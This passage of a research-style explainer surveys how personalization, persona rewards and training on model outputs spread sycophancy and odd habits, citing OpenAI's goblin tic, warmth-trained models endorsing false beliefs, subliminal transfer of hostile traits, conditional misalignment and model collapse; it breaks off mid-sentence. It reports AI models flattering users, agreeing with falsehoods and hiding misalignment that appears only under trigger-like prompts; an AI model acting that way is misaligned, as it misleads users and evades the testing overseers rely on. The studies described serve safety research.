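P(user u prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B, u) − r(A, u)))

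In *Personalization Methods Should Address Sycophancy Risks to Improve LLM Alignment*, Tolety, Mika and colleagues describe several ways to adapt a model to each user. One method infers a compact description of each person's tastes from a little feedback. Another scores qualities of a reply separately and combines the scores using weights that suit the user.

When a model adapts to each user, people with unusual tastes no longer have to accept what the majority likes. Suppose that 62 people in 100 pick the flattering reply 95% of the time, while the other 38 pick the candid reply 95% of the time. Overall, people pick the flattering reply about 61% of the time. If a model starts at even odds and training uses a penalty strength (β) of 1, a single reward shared by all users would make it flatter everyone about 61% of the time. A reward fitted to each group would make it flatter the first group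 95% of the time and the second group 5%.

The 38 people who dislike praise are much better off. But the other 62 now hear almost nothing but praise, and the overall share of flattering replies is still 61%, so a company that tracked only the average would see no change. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) makes a similar point about opinions: a model can reflect the whole population's values accurately and still favour the view of whichever user it is talking to.

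Tolety and colleagues argue that maximizing personalization with today's methods will almost inevitably produce sycophancy, because people reward replies that agree with them. They didn't test this claim. Fitting a reward model to each user could also reduce flattery for some people, since a model fitted to someone who wants blunt criticism should reward it.

Current methods may not adapt to people well enough to do either reliably. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on pairs of replies to the same question, one that met a particular user's criteria and one written to miss them. Five kinds of reward model designed or trained for personal preferences picked the right reply 49% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Gemini 3 Flash scored 72% to 76% without seeing any information about the user.

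The test put the fitted models at a disadvantage because it had only one question per user, and some of the methods are designed for several. It was also easier than intended for general models. Human graders rated the replies that missed the criteria as somewhat less helpful overall, so a model could often choose correctly by picking the more helpful reply.

Ma and colleagues didn't test whether reward models fitted to individual users favour agreement. There is better evidence about models shared across users. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports results for five shared models on questions they had scored correctly. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models switched to favouring it 12% to 87% of the time, depending on the model and the type of question. A developer who adapts one of these models to individual users may carry over this tendency.

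Another experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggests what might happen if a company scored replies by the qualities a user asks for. They had Claude Opus write grading instructions for 20 values, including supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded replies that validated the user's views and penalized those that challenged them. The researchers then trained copies of a small Llama model, some with instructions that emphasized a value and others with instructions that emphasized its opposite.

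After 1,000 training steps, the copies trained to emphasize the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites. This average gap of 3 points had grown from 0.3 at step 10 and 1.7 at step 500. For supportiveness, the final gap was 6 points. But the researchers had chosen values that seemed likely to cause this problem. When they picked 20 values at random, the copies trained to emphasize a value agreed inappropriately more often than their opposites for some values and less often for others. A user who asks for supportive replies might therefore get a model trained to agree with her, while a request for some other quality might not have this effect.

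### From one user's memory to the training data

Memory and training could reinforce each other. Suppose ChatGPT remembers that the kayak user is excited about her business and likes encouragement. It praises her plan more than it would have praised a stranger's, she presses the thumbs-up, and OpenAI trains the next model on the conversation. The next model could then learn from praise that the old one wrote only because of her profile. This sequence is inferred from separate findings, and none of the studies described here tests all of it.

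Memory could add flattery to later models' training data even if users don't prefer it. Suppose that 30% of a model's replies are flattering without memory and 50% are with it, and that users approve of 70% of replies, whether flattering or not. If a company fine-tunes on the approved replies, 50% of its examples will be flattering instead of 30%. Selecting approved replies doesn't remove the extra flattery, because users approve of flattering and other replies at the same rate.

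As with persona settings, what the next model learns would depend on whether the company keeps the memory with the conversation in the training data. If it does, the model can learn to praise people whose profiles suggest they want it, much as Williams and colleagues' model learned to single out gullible users. If the company removes the memory, perhaps to protect privacy, the training example doesn't show why the reply was so warm, and the model could learn to praise everyone's plans, including those of people who have turned memory off.

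Williams and colleagues came closest to testing this, because they gave their model a memory of each user while training it on feedback. But they supplied those memories themselves, rather than letting them build up from the model's own earlier flattery. They also didn't remove the memories from the training data to see whether the flattery spread to other users.

How a company collects feedback could weaken the connection. When a user compares two replies generated with the same memory, the extra flattery caused by that memory largely cancels out, as does the warmth of a shared persona. But fine-tuning a model on the reply the user picked would still pass the flattery on.

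## Can a persona that few users choose change the model for everyone?

The loop affects everyone only if something a model learns from some users reaches people who didn't ask for it. OpenAI has published a case in which a habit of mentioning goblins spread this way. The habit began with a persona that produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies, and it appeared again in a later model that never offered the persona.

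### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking the model's replies for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to check for those words too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time.

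Mentions rose further with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found where they were concentrated. Replies written under the Nerdy persona, then an option on ChatGPT's personality menu, contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Goblins were therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy replies as in the rest:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

The persona's instructions told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language", but the parts that OpenAI has published don't mention creatures.

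The company traced the habit to a reward it had used in reinforcement learning to encourage the Nerdy style. It compared the reward's scores for replies to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, replies with those words tended to score higher.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. But during training, creature words such as "goblin" increased by nearly the same proportion in replies written without the instructions as in those written with them. The words could still be much rarer in ordinary replies. If mentions went from 10 to 20 per thousand Nerdy replies, for example, they might have gone from 0.13 to 0.26 per thousand ordinary ones.

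In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy persona, and mentions of the creatures fell. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, and that model mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never offered the Nerdy persona. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing the two words. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. As a stopgap, OpenAI instructed its coding tool, Codex, never to talk about such creatures unless they were clearly relevant, an instruction quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

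OpenAI describes what happened as a feedback loop:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded replies contain a distinctive verbal tic.
3. The tic appears more often in the replies that the model writes during training.
4. The company uses some of those replies as examples for fine-tuning.
5. The model becomes even more inclined to produce the tic.

OpenAI measured the reward's bias toward creature mentions and the growth of the habit, and it found creature examples in GPT-5.5's training data. The claim that those examples contributed to the habit in GPT-5.5 is an inference. To confirm it, OpenAI would have to train one copy of the model with the examples and one without, and it hasn't reported doing so.

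### A reward that users didn't set

The goblin metaphors are only partly an example of the loop between users' choices and later models. OpenAI designed the Nerdy reward itself instead of building it from users' ratings, so the habit could spread even if no user liked it. The metaphors also didn't flatter users, who mainly contributed by complaining about them.

The case is still relevant to flattery, because the persona's small audience did not limit its influence. A company decides how much to train each persona, and it may train heavily for one that few users choose. If OpenAI rewarded Friendly replies partly according to users' ratings, what the model learned could also affect the replies given to people who never chose Friendly. Flattery would also be harder to trace, because OpenAI could search its data for "goblin" but could not find undeserved praise by searching for a single word.

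### Why the habit didn't stay with the persona

The weights that process a persona's instructions also produce every other reply. A simplified formula shows why rewarding a habit under one persona can affect the rest:

ln(odds of a creature word) = s + pN

N is 1 when the model has the Nerdy instructions and 0 when it doesn't. The number s represents whatever in the weights affects every reply, and p represents whatever responds only to the instructions. When a Nerdy reply that mentions a goblin scores well, training can make such replies more likely by raising either s or p, and a simple training step raises both equally. If each rises by 0.1, the odds of a creature word increase by about 22% with the instructions and 11% without them. Low scores for creature words in ordinary replies would push s back down, but ordinary replies aren't scored when the reward applies only to Nerdy ones.

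A real model's billions of weights don't divide so neatly. But OpenAI found nearly equal relative increases with and without the instructions, as the formula predicts if most of the change goes into s.

Fine-tuning on the model's own replies can spread the habit further. As a rough estimate, suppose a company fine-tuned a new model on a random sample of ChatGPT's replies, with the persona instructions removed. By OpenAI's figures, Nerdy replies would make up only 2.5% of the sample but contain two-thirds of its goblin mentions. If the new model copied the sample faithfully, it would mention goblins about 2.9 times as often as the old model did in its non-Nerdy replies.

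Flattery would spread much less this way, because it is already common. Suppose 60% of a persona's replies were flattering, compared with 30% of all others. If the persona produced 2.5% of replies, the overall rate would rise only from 30% to 30.75%. If it produced 20%, the rate would rise to 36%. A niche persona can therefore spread a rare tic through the data, but only a popular one would spread flattery, unless the company gave the persona's replies extra weight.

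### Does a warmer model agree more?

Agreement with false beliefs might come with warmth, as goblins came with playfulness. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this with five models, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama. They asked GPT-4o to make 3,667 replies from real ChatGPT conversations warmer without changing their meaning or facts. They fine-tuned the five models on the rewritten replies, then compared them with the original models on questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

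The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points, ranging from 4.9 points on trivia to 8.6 on medicine. The paper's abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 points, which is larger than any of these task averages.

The gap also depended on what else the user wrote:

| User's message | Extra errors by the warm models |
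|---|---|
| Question only | 7.4 points |
| Question with admiration for or deference to the model | 5.2 points |
| Question with an expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
| Question with a false belief | 11.0 points |
| Question with a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

In one example, a user who was feeling down suggested that the Earth was flat. The original model corrected the mistake, while the warm one offered sympathy and agreed. The gap between the two models did not change significantly when users expressed happiness or anger. If the same is true of advice, the kayak user would have run a greater risk by saying her job made her miserable than by saying she was excited about boats.

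Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations for the drop in accuracy. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest Llama, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average gap only to 7.0 points. The most informative check was to fine-tune three models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models did about as well as the originals or better, with changes ranging from 3 points more errors to 13 points fewer. The drop therefore came from something about the warm replies, not from fine-tuning in general.

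Instructing a model to be warm had a weaker and less consistent effect than training it to be warm, but accuracy still fell by up to 14 points for Qwen 32B and 12 for the larger Llama when users stated a false belief. A persona could therefore make replies less accurate for the people who choose it, even before any of those replies are used to train a model.

The researchers may have taught the models some of the agreement directly, since their idea of a warm style included validating language and they compared only 50 of the rewritten replies with the originals. They also rewarded only warmth during training, whereas a company could reward accuracy too. Because they trained the models to be warm with everyone, the experiment can't show whether warmth trained under one persona would spread to the others. It does suggest that if the warmth spread, some errors probably would too.

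### Traits that pass through unrelated data

OpenAI could find the goblins because the word was in the data. A trait can also pass between models through data that never mentions it, as Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) found in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They threw out anything that wasn't a properly formatted list and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the rest. Asked for its favourite animal, the new copy picked owls more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning. Lists from a model without the owl instruction had no such effect.

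More serious traits also passed from one model to another. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure computer code, which is known to make a model broadly hostile. Copies of GPT-4.1 trained on that model's number lists gave harmful or hostile answers almost 10% of the time. The rate was about 8% for copies trained on its worked solutions to maths problems, although the researchers had removed wrong answers and anything suspicious. It was below 1% for copies trained on the output of well-behaved models.

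One model reliably passed the trait to another only when both had started from the same weights. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed their preferences to each other, apparently because they share a starting point, but GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen, an open model from another company, did not do so reliably.

Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps to explain this, and a simplified version of it fits in a few lines. Suppose a teacher model and a student model start with the same weights, and training then moves the teacher's weights by a small amount d. On any input, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by roughly Jd, where J is a matrix that records how much each output changes when each weight changes. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move in proportion to JᵀJd. The size of this movement in the teacher's direction is proportional to

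d · (JᵀJd) = |Jd|²

which can't be negative. Imitating the teacher on anything at all, including lists of numbers, therefore moves the student towards the teacher, except in the rare case where Jd is zero. If the models had started with different weights, d would no longer be small and the argument would fail. The theorem covers one small step, so it can't tell us how strong a trait will be after long training.

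The effect may be fragile in practice. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied it in open models using LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Whether a preference was passed on depended on the size of the add-on, and the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead. It also mostly disappeared when they tested the model with different standing instructions from those used in training. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, Qwen mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers with its training instructions, but in about 13% with no instructions. The rate before training was 8.9%.

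These results may not carry over to OpenAI's models. Ibrahim and colleagues state that OpenAI's fine-tuning service trains all of GPT-4o's weights. If it does the same for the GPT-4.1 models, Cloud and colleagues found the effect without LoRA, but Nief and colleagues say that OpenAI doesn't disclose how the service works. Restricting the data further may not help much. *The Balloon Effect* (2026) covers six kinds of restricted text, including punctuation and DNA-like sequences, and concludes that traits pass through whichever channel remains available.

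Hidden transfer of a persona is mainly a concern when a company builds a new model on the same base as the model that wrote its training data. Using a different base should largely prevent it, but wouldn't stop the new model from copying explicit mentions of goblins in the text. Cloud and colleagues tested favourite animals, favourite trees and hostile behaviour, but not flattery, so whether flattery can pass through unrelated data is still unknown.

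### Can training keep a style with its prompt?

A persona that few users choose can sometimes change the model for everyone. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model almost never used Spanish afterwards unless told to, though it still often wrote in capitals. They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model in ways that affect every reply.

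To keep a habit from spreading, the instruction has to describe it. In another test, Tan and colleagues trained a model on insecure code and tried to keep it from becoming broadly hostile. Instructions that mentioned malice or subtle errors worked, but a similarly worded instruction that mentioned neither failed. This may partly explain why the goblins spread, since the Nerdy instructions called for playfulness but not for creatures. Instructions to be friendly don't call for endorsing false beliefs either, so they might do little to contain that habit. The comparison is loose, however, because OpenAI's model picked up its habit through reinforcement learning, while Tan and colleagues only fine-tuned theirs on examples.

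Flattery may be hard to contain even when the instructions do describe it. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, trained models on examples that combined a wanted habit with an unwanted one. In one case the model introduced itself and then flattered the user, and in another it wrote in French and in capitals. They then tested the models with an ordinary instruction to be a helpful assistant:

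| Training | Sycophancy score (0–100) | Letters in capitals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8 | 4.9% |
| Examples with the unwanted habit | 72.3 | 90.5% |
| The same examples, with an instruction asking for the habit | 56.5 | 9.1% |

With the instruction, only about 5% of the increase in capitals remained, but about 64% of the increase in sycophancy did. The two tests used different models, so some of the difference may come from the models rather than the habits. Still, flattery may not stay confined to a persona as well as capital letters do.

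Dymkiewicz and colleagues had much more success when they also showed the model how to behave without the instruction. They paired examples without flattery, 5% of the total, with a wide range of other instructions, and repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training. The sycophancy score fell to 22.9, slightly below where it had started. When they used the same 5% but attached the instruction to flatter to every example, the score was 47.1. In the goblin formula, the clean examples lower s without changing p. The method depends on identifying clean examples correctly, because across the researchers' tests, unwanted behaviour spread substantially more when some of it was let into that set.

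A habit that seems confined can also reappear when a conversation resembles the training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful answers to a set of ordinary questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were harmful, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip. In another experiment, a model trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour seemed safe in ordinary tests, but still misbehaved when prompts resembled the insecure-code training. A company could therefore miss a persona's habits if it tests for them only under default settings. OpenAI calls Codex "quite nerdy", and its employees noticed GPT-5.5's goblins as soon as they tried the model there.

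Another option is to train separate weights for each persona. *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026) describes a system that gives each persona its own LoRA add-on and leaves the shared model fixed, so feedback on one persona can't alter the others. If ChatGPT had worked this way, the Nerdy reward could not have changed ordinary replies directly. The goblins could still have appeared in GPT-5.5 if OpenAI had fine-tuned the next shared model on Nerdy replies.

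## What happens when models are trained on the output of earlier models?

OpenAI found mentions of goblins in the examples it had used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, so a habit can be copied from one model to the next. Even if nobody prefers one reply to another, a model trained on an earlier model's output will also lose some of what that model could write, and the next model will lose a little more. Model collapse begins this way, even when the model is as simple as a bell curve.

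### Copying a bell curve

Suppose that people's heights follow a bell curve. A statistician measures 100 people, calculates the mean and the variance (the average squared distance from the mean), and throws the measurements away. She then draws 100 imaginary heights from the bell curve with that mean and variance, fits a new curve to them, and repeats.

The standard method, maximum likelihood, picks the curve that makes the sample most probable. It measures spread around the sample's own mean, which fits the sample better than the true mean does, so it slightly underestimates the variance. With n samples, the expected estimate is (n − 1)/n of the true variance, or 99% when n is 100. Each round loses another 1%, so after 100 rounds the expected variance, as a share of the original, is

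0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

A few lucky runs pull that average up. In a typical run, only about 13% of the variance is left.

The statistician can remove the bias by dividing by n − 1 instead of n. The expected variance then stays the same from round to round, but in a typical run the variance still shrinks to about 36% of its starting value after 100 rounds, because the errors multiply. If the variance grows by 10% in one round and shrinks by 10% in the next, it ends up at 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 of its starting value. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, proved that even with the corrected estimate, the variance eventually falls to zero if the sample size stays fixed.

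The mean drifts too. Each new fit misses the previous mean by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and nothing corrects the error. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that this drift, not the shrinking spread, is why the fitted curve in the theorem keeps moving further from the original. After enough rounds, the imaginary people would all be nearly the same height, which would probably differ from the original mean.

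### Why rare cases vanish first

Suppose 1% of a model's replies open with a joke. A sample of 100 replies has a 37% chance of containing none of these. For an opening that appears in 10% of replies, the chance of missing it is about 1 in 38,000. If the next model learns only by counting how often each opening appears in the sample, it gives a missing opening a probability of zero, and later models trained the same way on its output will never produce that opening either.

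Common openings can disappear too, but they have to become rare first. Eventually only one opening is left. Each opening's chance of being the one left equals its original share, so the joke would be the one left in 1% of runs.

Real language models don't just count, and they can produce phrases that weren't in their training data. Shumailov and colleagues list two sources of error besides small samples. A model may be too simple for its data, like a single bell curve fitted to data with two humps, or the training procedure may be flawed. These errors can add false material as well as remove true material.

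### Replacing old data or adding to it

Shumailov and colleagues tested for collapse in OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, which they fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles. They had the model write a continuation of each passage, fine-tuned the next model on those continuations, and repeated the process for nine generations. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real articles had cut perplexity from 115 to 34. When they kept none of the real text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points in later models. When they mixed in a random 10% of the original data at each generation, performance fell only slightly.

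The later models favoured text that the original model was likely to write, but they also wrote some that it would never have produced. In an example from *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, the ninth-generation model continues a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

The researchers generated the continuations with beam search, which may have sped up the decline. Beam search looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing one at random, so unusual wording was already scarce in the next model's training data.

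Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that most earlier studies had replaced the old data at every round, whereas on the web, new text joins the text that is already there. They trained small language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and either replaced the previous dataset with each model's stories or added the stories to it. Replacing the data raised the error every time, while adding to it kept the error steady or lowered it.

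The larger dataset was only part of the reason. When the researchers replaced the old stories with a growing number of synthetic ones, the models still got worse, though more slowly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories, so the experiment shows the value of keeping the original data, even if a model wrote it.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also worked out the error for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If c is the error of a model fitted to the real data alone, then after n rounds

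replacing: error = c × n

adding: error = c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

When each new batch is added to the earlier data, the newest batch is only 1/n of the dataset by round n. Its noise therefore moves the fit by 1/n as much as in the first round, and adds 1/n² as much squared error. The sum of these terms, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ..., never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

| Rounds | Replace the data | Replace it with a growing synthetic set | Add to the data |
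|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1c | 1c | 1c |
| 10 | 10c | 2.9c | 1.55c |
| 100 | 100c | 5.2c | 1.63c |

Adding data doesn't always prevent the damage. In a test on pictures of faces, the error still rose slowly, and the models stopped generating details such as glasses. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which a different image model got worse quickly despite accumulating data. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that, according to later theoretical work, accumulation avoids collapse only under certain mathematical conditions.

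### How much synthetic data is too much?

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) defines collapse differently from Gerstgrasser and colleagues, which is why the two papers seem to contradict each other. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mean error that keeps growing from round to round. *Strong Model Collapse* means the extra error that synthetic data adds when mixed with real data, and it reports that this error generally persists unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. A model with an error of 1.64c has avoided collapse in the first sense but not in the second.

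Schaeffer and colleagues found eight different definitions of model collapse in 28 papers, including any rise in error, error that grows without limit and the loss of rare cases. They argue that the most catastrophic predictions assume developers throw away all their old data, which developers don't do. But the researchers consider the loss of rare cases a real threat.

Adding fresh data in every round also helps. If 10 of the 100 samples in each round of the bell-curve example are new measurements of real people, the expected variance settles at about 95% of the original instead of falling to zero. But the mean is still typically off by 0.22 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 for a curve fitted to 100 real people.

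More complicated models may need a larger share of fresh data. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) studies diffusion models, which generate images and other data by gradually removing noise. With only 10% fresh data per round, errors built up and the output became more scattered, not narrower. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) describes some studies in which a small share of synthetic data did serious harm and others in which synthetic data was useful, so no single percentage is safe for every model.

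The kind of synthetic data also matters. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models on different mixtures of web text and text written by a model. Some of this synthetic text rephrased real web pages, and some consisted of newly written textbooks. The researchers scored the models on how well they predicted text from other sources, such as Wikipedia.

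Large training runs on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same score 5 to 10 times faster than runs on web text alone. Rephrased text alone was no faster than web text, and model-written textbooks alone were clearly worse. A mixture with one-third textbooks eventually beat plain web text, but a mixture with two-thirds did not. Rephrasing probably works better because each page still contains something a person wrote, while a textbook contains only what the model could produce from a few prompts.

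Kang and colleagues trained for only one round, so a mixture that helped in their study might still do harm after ten rounds. They also compared the mixtures with unfiltered web text, and the advantage might be smaller for a company that already cleans its data.

### What a filter can and can't do

Developers can have a person, a program or another model check synthetic data before they train on it. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) links this kind of checking to improvement in the near term and convergence in the long term.

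Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. The filter triples the odds that an answer is correct, so 82% of the accepted answers are correct. If the next model copies them faithfully and the developer filters again, the figure rises to 93%. Another round of training and filtering raises it to 98%.

But suppose that on a few topics the verifier favors wrong answers, accepting 90% of them and only 30% of correct ones. On those topics, accuracy falls from 60% to 33%, then 14%, then 5%. The model ends up producing the answers the verifier tends to accept, whether or not they are correct. Average accuracy across all topics could still rise, which would hide the decline.

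A filter also can't restore anything the model has stopped writing. For example, if none of the sampled replies open with a joke, none of the filtered replies will either.

### When a bias grows with each round

Models can also exaggerate a pattern in their data, and retraining can compound the exaggeration. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of software that labels photos of female healthcare workers. Two-thirds of the women are nurses and one-third are doctors, but the photos don't show which. Software that always picks the likelier label will call every woman a nurse. If people post the labelled photos and the developer trains on them, the next dataset will contain too many nurses. Software that picks "nurse" at random two-thirds of the time gets more individual labels wrong, but leaves the proportions unchanged.

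Taori and Hashimoto turn this into a limit on how far a bias can grow. Each round adds m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the current model. If training never exaggerates the bias in a dataset by more than δ, the total increase is at most

δ × (m + k) / m

The limit is 2δ when people label half of the new examples and 5δ when they label a fifth. It holds for any number of rounds because the human labels keep offsetting the drift in the data.

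In their experiments, the bias grew most where the first model already exaggerated it. One image classifier was trained on a dataset in which half the pictures were of dogs. After 90 rounds, its share of dog labels had risen by only 0.8 percentage points, even though the model had labelled 80% of the new pictures. Another model labelled the gender of people in photos of activities such as cooking, where about 70% of the people in the data were women. The first version labelled 90% of them as women, and after 16 rounds this had risen to 97%. In activities where most people were men, the share labelled as men grew.

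Taori and Hashimoto also used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to complete sentences. Over 13 rounds, the average number of quotation marks per completion rose from 0.4 to 0.6 when the model generated words partly at random, and from 2.5 to 5.7 when it used beam search. The increase with beam search was larger than the formula had predicted, though the formula's assumptions may not hold for text generated with that method.

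An assistant trained by reinforcement learning may behave more like the software that labels every woman a nurse. In the earlier kayak example, a 62% preference for flattery could become flattery 99% of the time if the penalty for straying was light. That makes δ 37 points. Even if people wrote half the new data, the limit would be 74 points, which has no effect because a rate that starts at 62% can rise by only 38.

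### How much of the web is AI-written?

Many developers train on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million of its pages from 2019 to 2026 and ran AI detectors on them. They corrected for the detectors' mistakes, partly by checking how often the detectors flagged pages from before 2022, when very little text was AI-written. They estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025.

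Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) gives a figure of 10% for English-language pages in July 2026, much lower than Visokay and colleagues' English-only estimate of 33%. Both teams used Common Crawl and a detector called Open Pangram, but Pew reported the share of pages the detector flagged, without correcting for those it missed. Visokay and colleagues also left out pages with very little text. It isn't clear how much of the gap these differences explain, so the exact share remains uncertain.

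AI text is more common on new pages. Pew found signs of it on over a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) found that AI had written or helped to write about 35% of newly published English-language websites by mid-2025. The marketing agency Graphite estimates that about half of new articles are mainly AI-generated, a share that has changed little since early 2025, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). That is well below Europol's forecast of 90% of online content for 2026, reported in Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

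Dolezal and colleagues also found that the AI-written sites were more similar to one another in meaning than other sites were, and scored about twice as high for positive sentiment. A model trained on recent web pages may therefore pick up some of the cheerfulness of earlier assistants. The researchers found no significant sign that writing styles across the web were becoming more alike or that factual errors were becoming more common.

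### Does this apply to today's models?

A company that trains on web data can choose which pages to use. In Visokay and colleagues' data, AI text appeared on about 30% of .com pages but only about 6% of .edu or .gov pages. It was also less than half as common on the most heavily linked sites as on the least linked. A developer who favours established sources and keeps older crawls will therefore train on less AI text than the overall figure suggests.

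If models wrote 24% of the new text in each round and people wrote the rest, Taori and Hashimoto's limit would be about 1.3δ, which is fairly reassuring. But the formula assumes that a single model wrote all the synthetic text, and the web contains text from many. Dolezal and colleagues consider it an open question whether collapse depends on a model training on its own family's output.

*Model Collapse* (2026) notes that researchers have so far seen model collapse mainly in experiments. These experiments mostly used small models and either no real data or a fixed share of it. Companies, by contrast, keep their human-written text and choose their synthetic data deliberately, so a general breakdown seems unlikely. Gradual loss of rare material is harder to rule out, because a model can do well on average while getting worse at unusual dialects or minority views.

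Dolezal and colleagues expect AI text on the web to affect pretraining but probably not the later stages, which mostly use newly made data. But as the goblin case shows, that new data can come from the company's own models, so the later stages can also train on AI text.

### Chance and preference

Chance decided what was lost in the bell-curve and joke examples, but users' preferences can also affect what survives. Suppose that 10% of a model's replies are flattering, and that each new model copies a sample of 100 replies from the previous model. If flattering replies are no more likely than others to enter the sample, all replies eventually become flattering in 10% of runs, and none are in the other 90%. If each flattering reply is 5% more likely to enter, for instance because users like it, all replies eventually become flattering in about 63% of runs.

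A larger sample reduces the effect of chance but not the effect of users' preferences. With a million replies per round, chance alone would barely change the mix over 100 rounds. The 5% advantage would still multiply the odds of flattery by 1.05 each round, raising its share from 10% to about 94%. Chance would also tend to remove different things from different companies' models, while a shared user preference would push them all in the same direction.

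## What changes when users pick which outputs are kept?

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) shows what happens when users' choices decide which outputs the next model learns from. Its main example is the image generator Midjourney, which shows four pictures for each request and lets the user enlarge a favourite. The JourneyDB dataset contains only the pictures that users enlarged, so a model trained on it does not learn from the ones they passed over.

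### How small preferences compound

Each round of the process has three steps:

1. The current model produces K outputs.
2. A user picks one. The chance of picking an output with score r is e^r divided by the sum of e^score over all K outputs. With two outputs, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.
3. The next model trains on the picks, either alone or mixed with reference data, which is training data from outside the loop.

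Nobody builds a reward model or tells the next model what users rejected, but their preferences still get into it. If users choose from a very large number of outputs, then

new probability of an output = old probability × e^r / (average of e^r)

After t rounds, the odds of one output against another grow by a factor of e^(t × the difference in their scores). Ferbach and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning with a penalty strength (β) of 1/t gives the same result. In the kayak example, a score difference of 0.5 and a β of 0.1 led to odds of 148 to 1 in favour of flattery. Ten rounds of picking favourites from a very large set would lead to the same odds without reinforcement learning.

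The researchers also prove that the average of e^r rises in each round by at least

((K − 1) / K) × (variance of e^r) / e^(r_max)

where r_max is the highest score among the outputs that the first model could produce. The more the outputs differ in score, the more users gain by choosing. But the average can't exceed e^(r_max), so the gains must eventually shrink to nothing, which is possible only if the variance does too. In the end, every output has the top score.

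Users' choices remove variety only in the qualities users care about. Outputs that tie for the top score keep their original proportions, so if users don't care whether an answer comes as a list or a paragraph, their choices won't remove either format, although chance still might.

### Two styles of reply

Suppose a model writes agreeable and candid replies and shows each user two replies at random. When the two differ in style, users pick the agreeable one 60% of the time. If p is the share of agreeable replies, both replies are agreeable in p² of the pairs, and the styles differ in 2p(1 − p) of them. The next model's share is therefore

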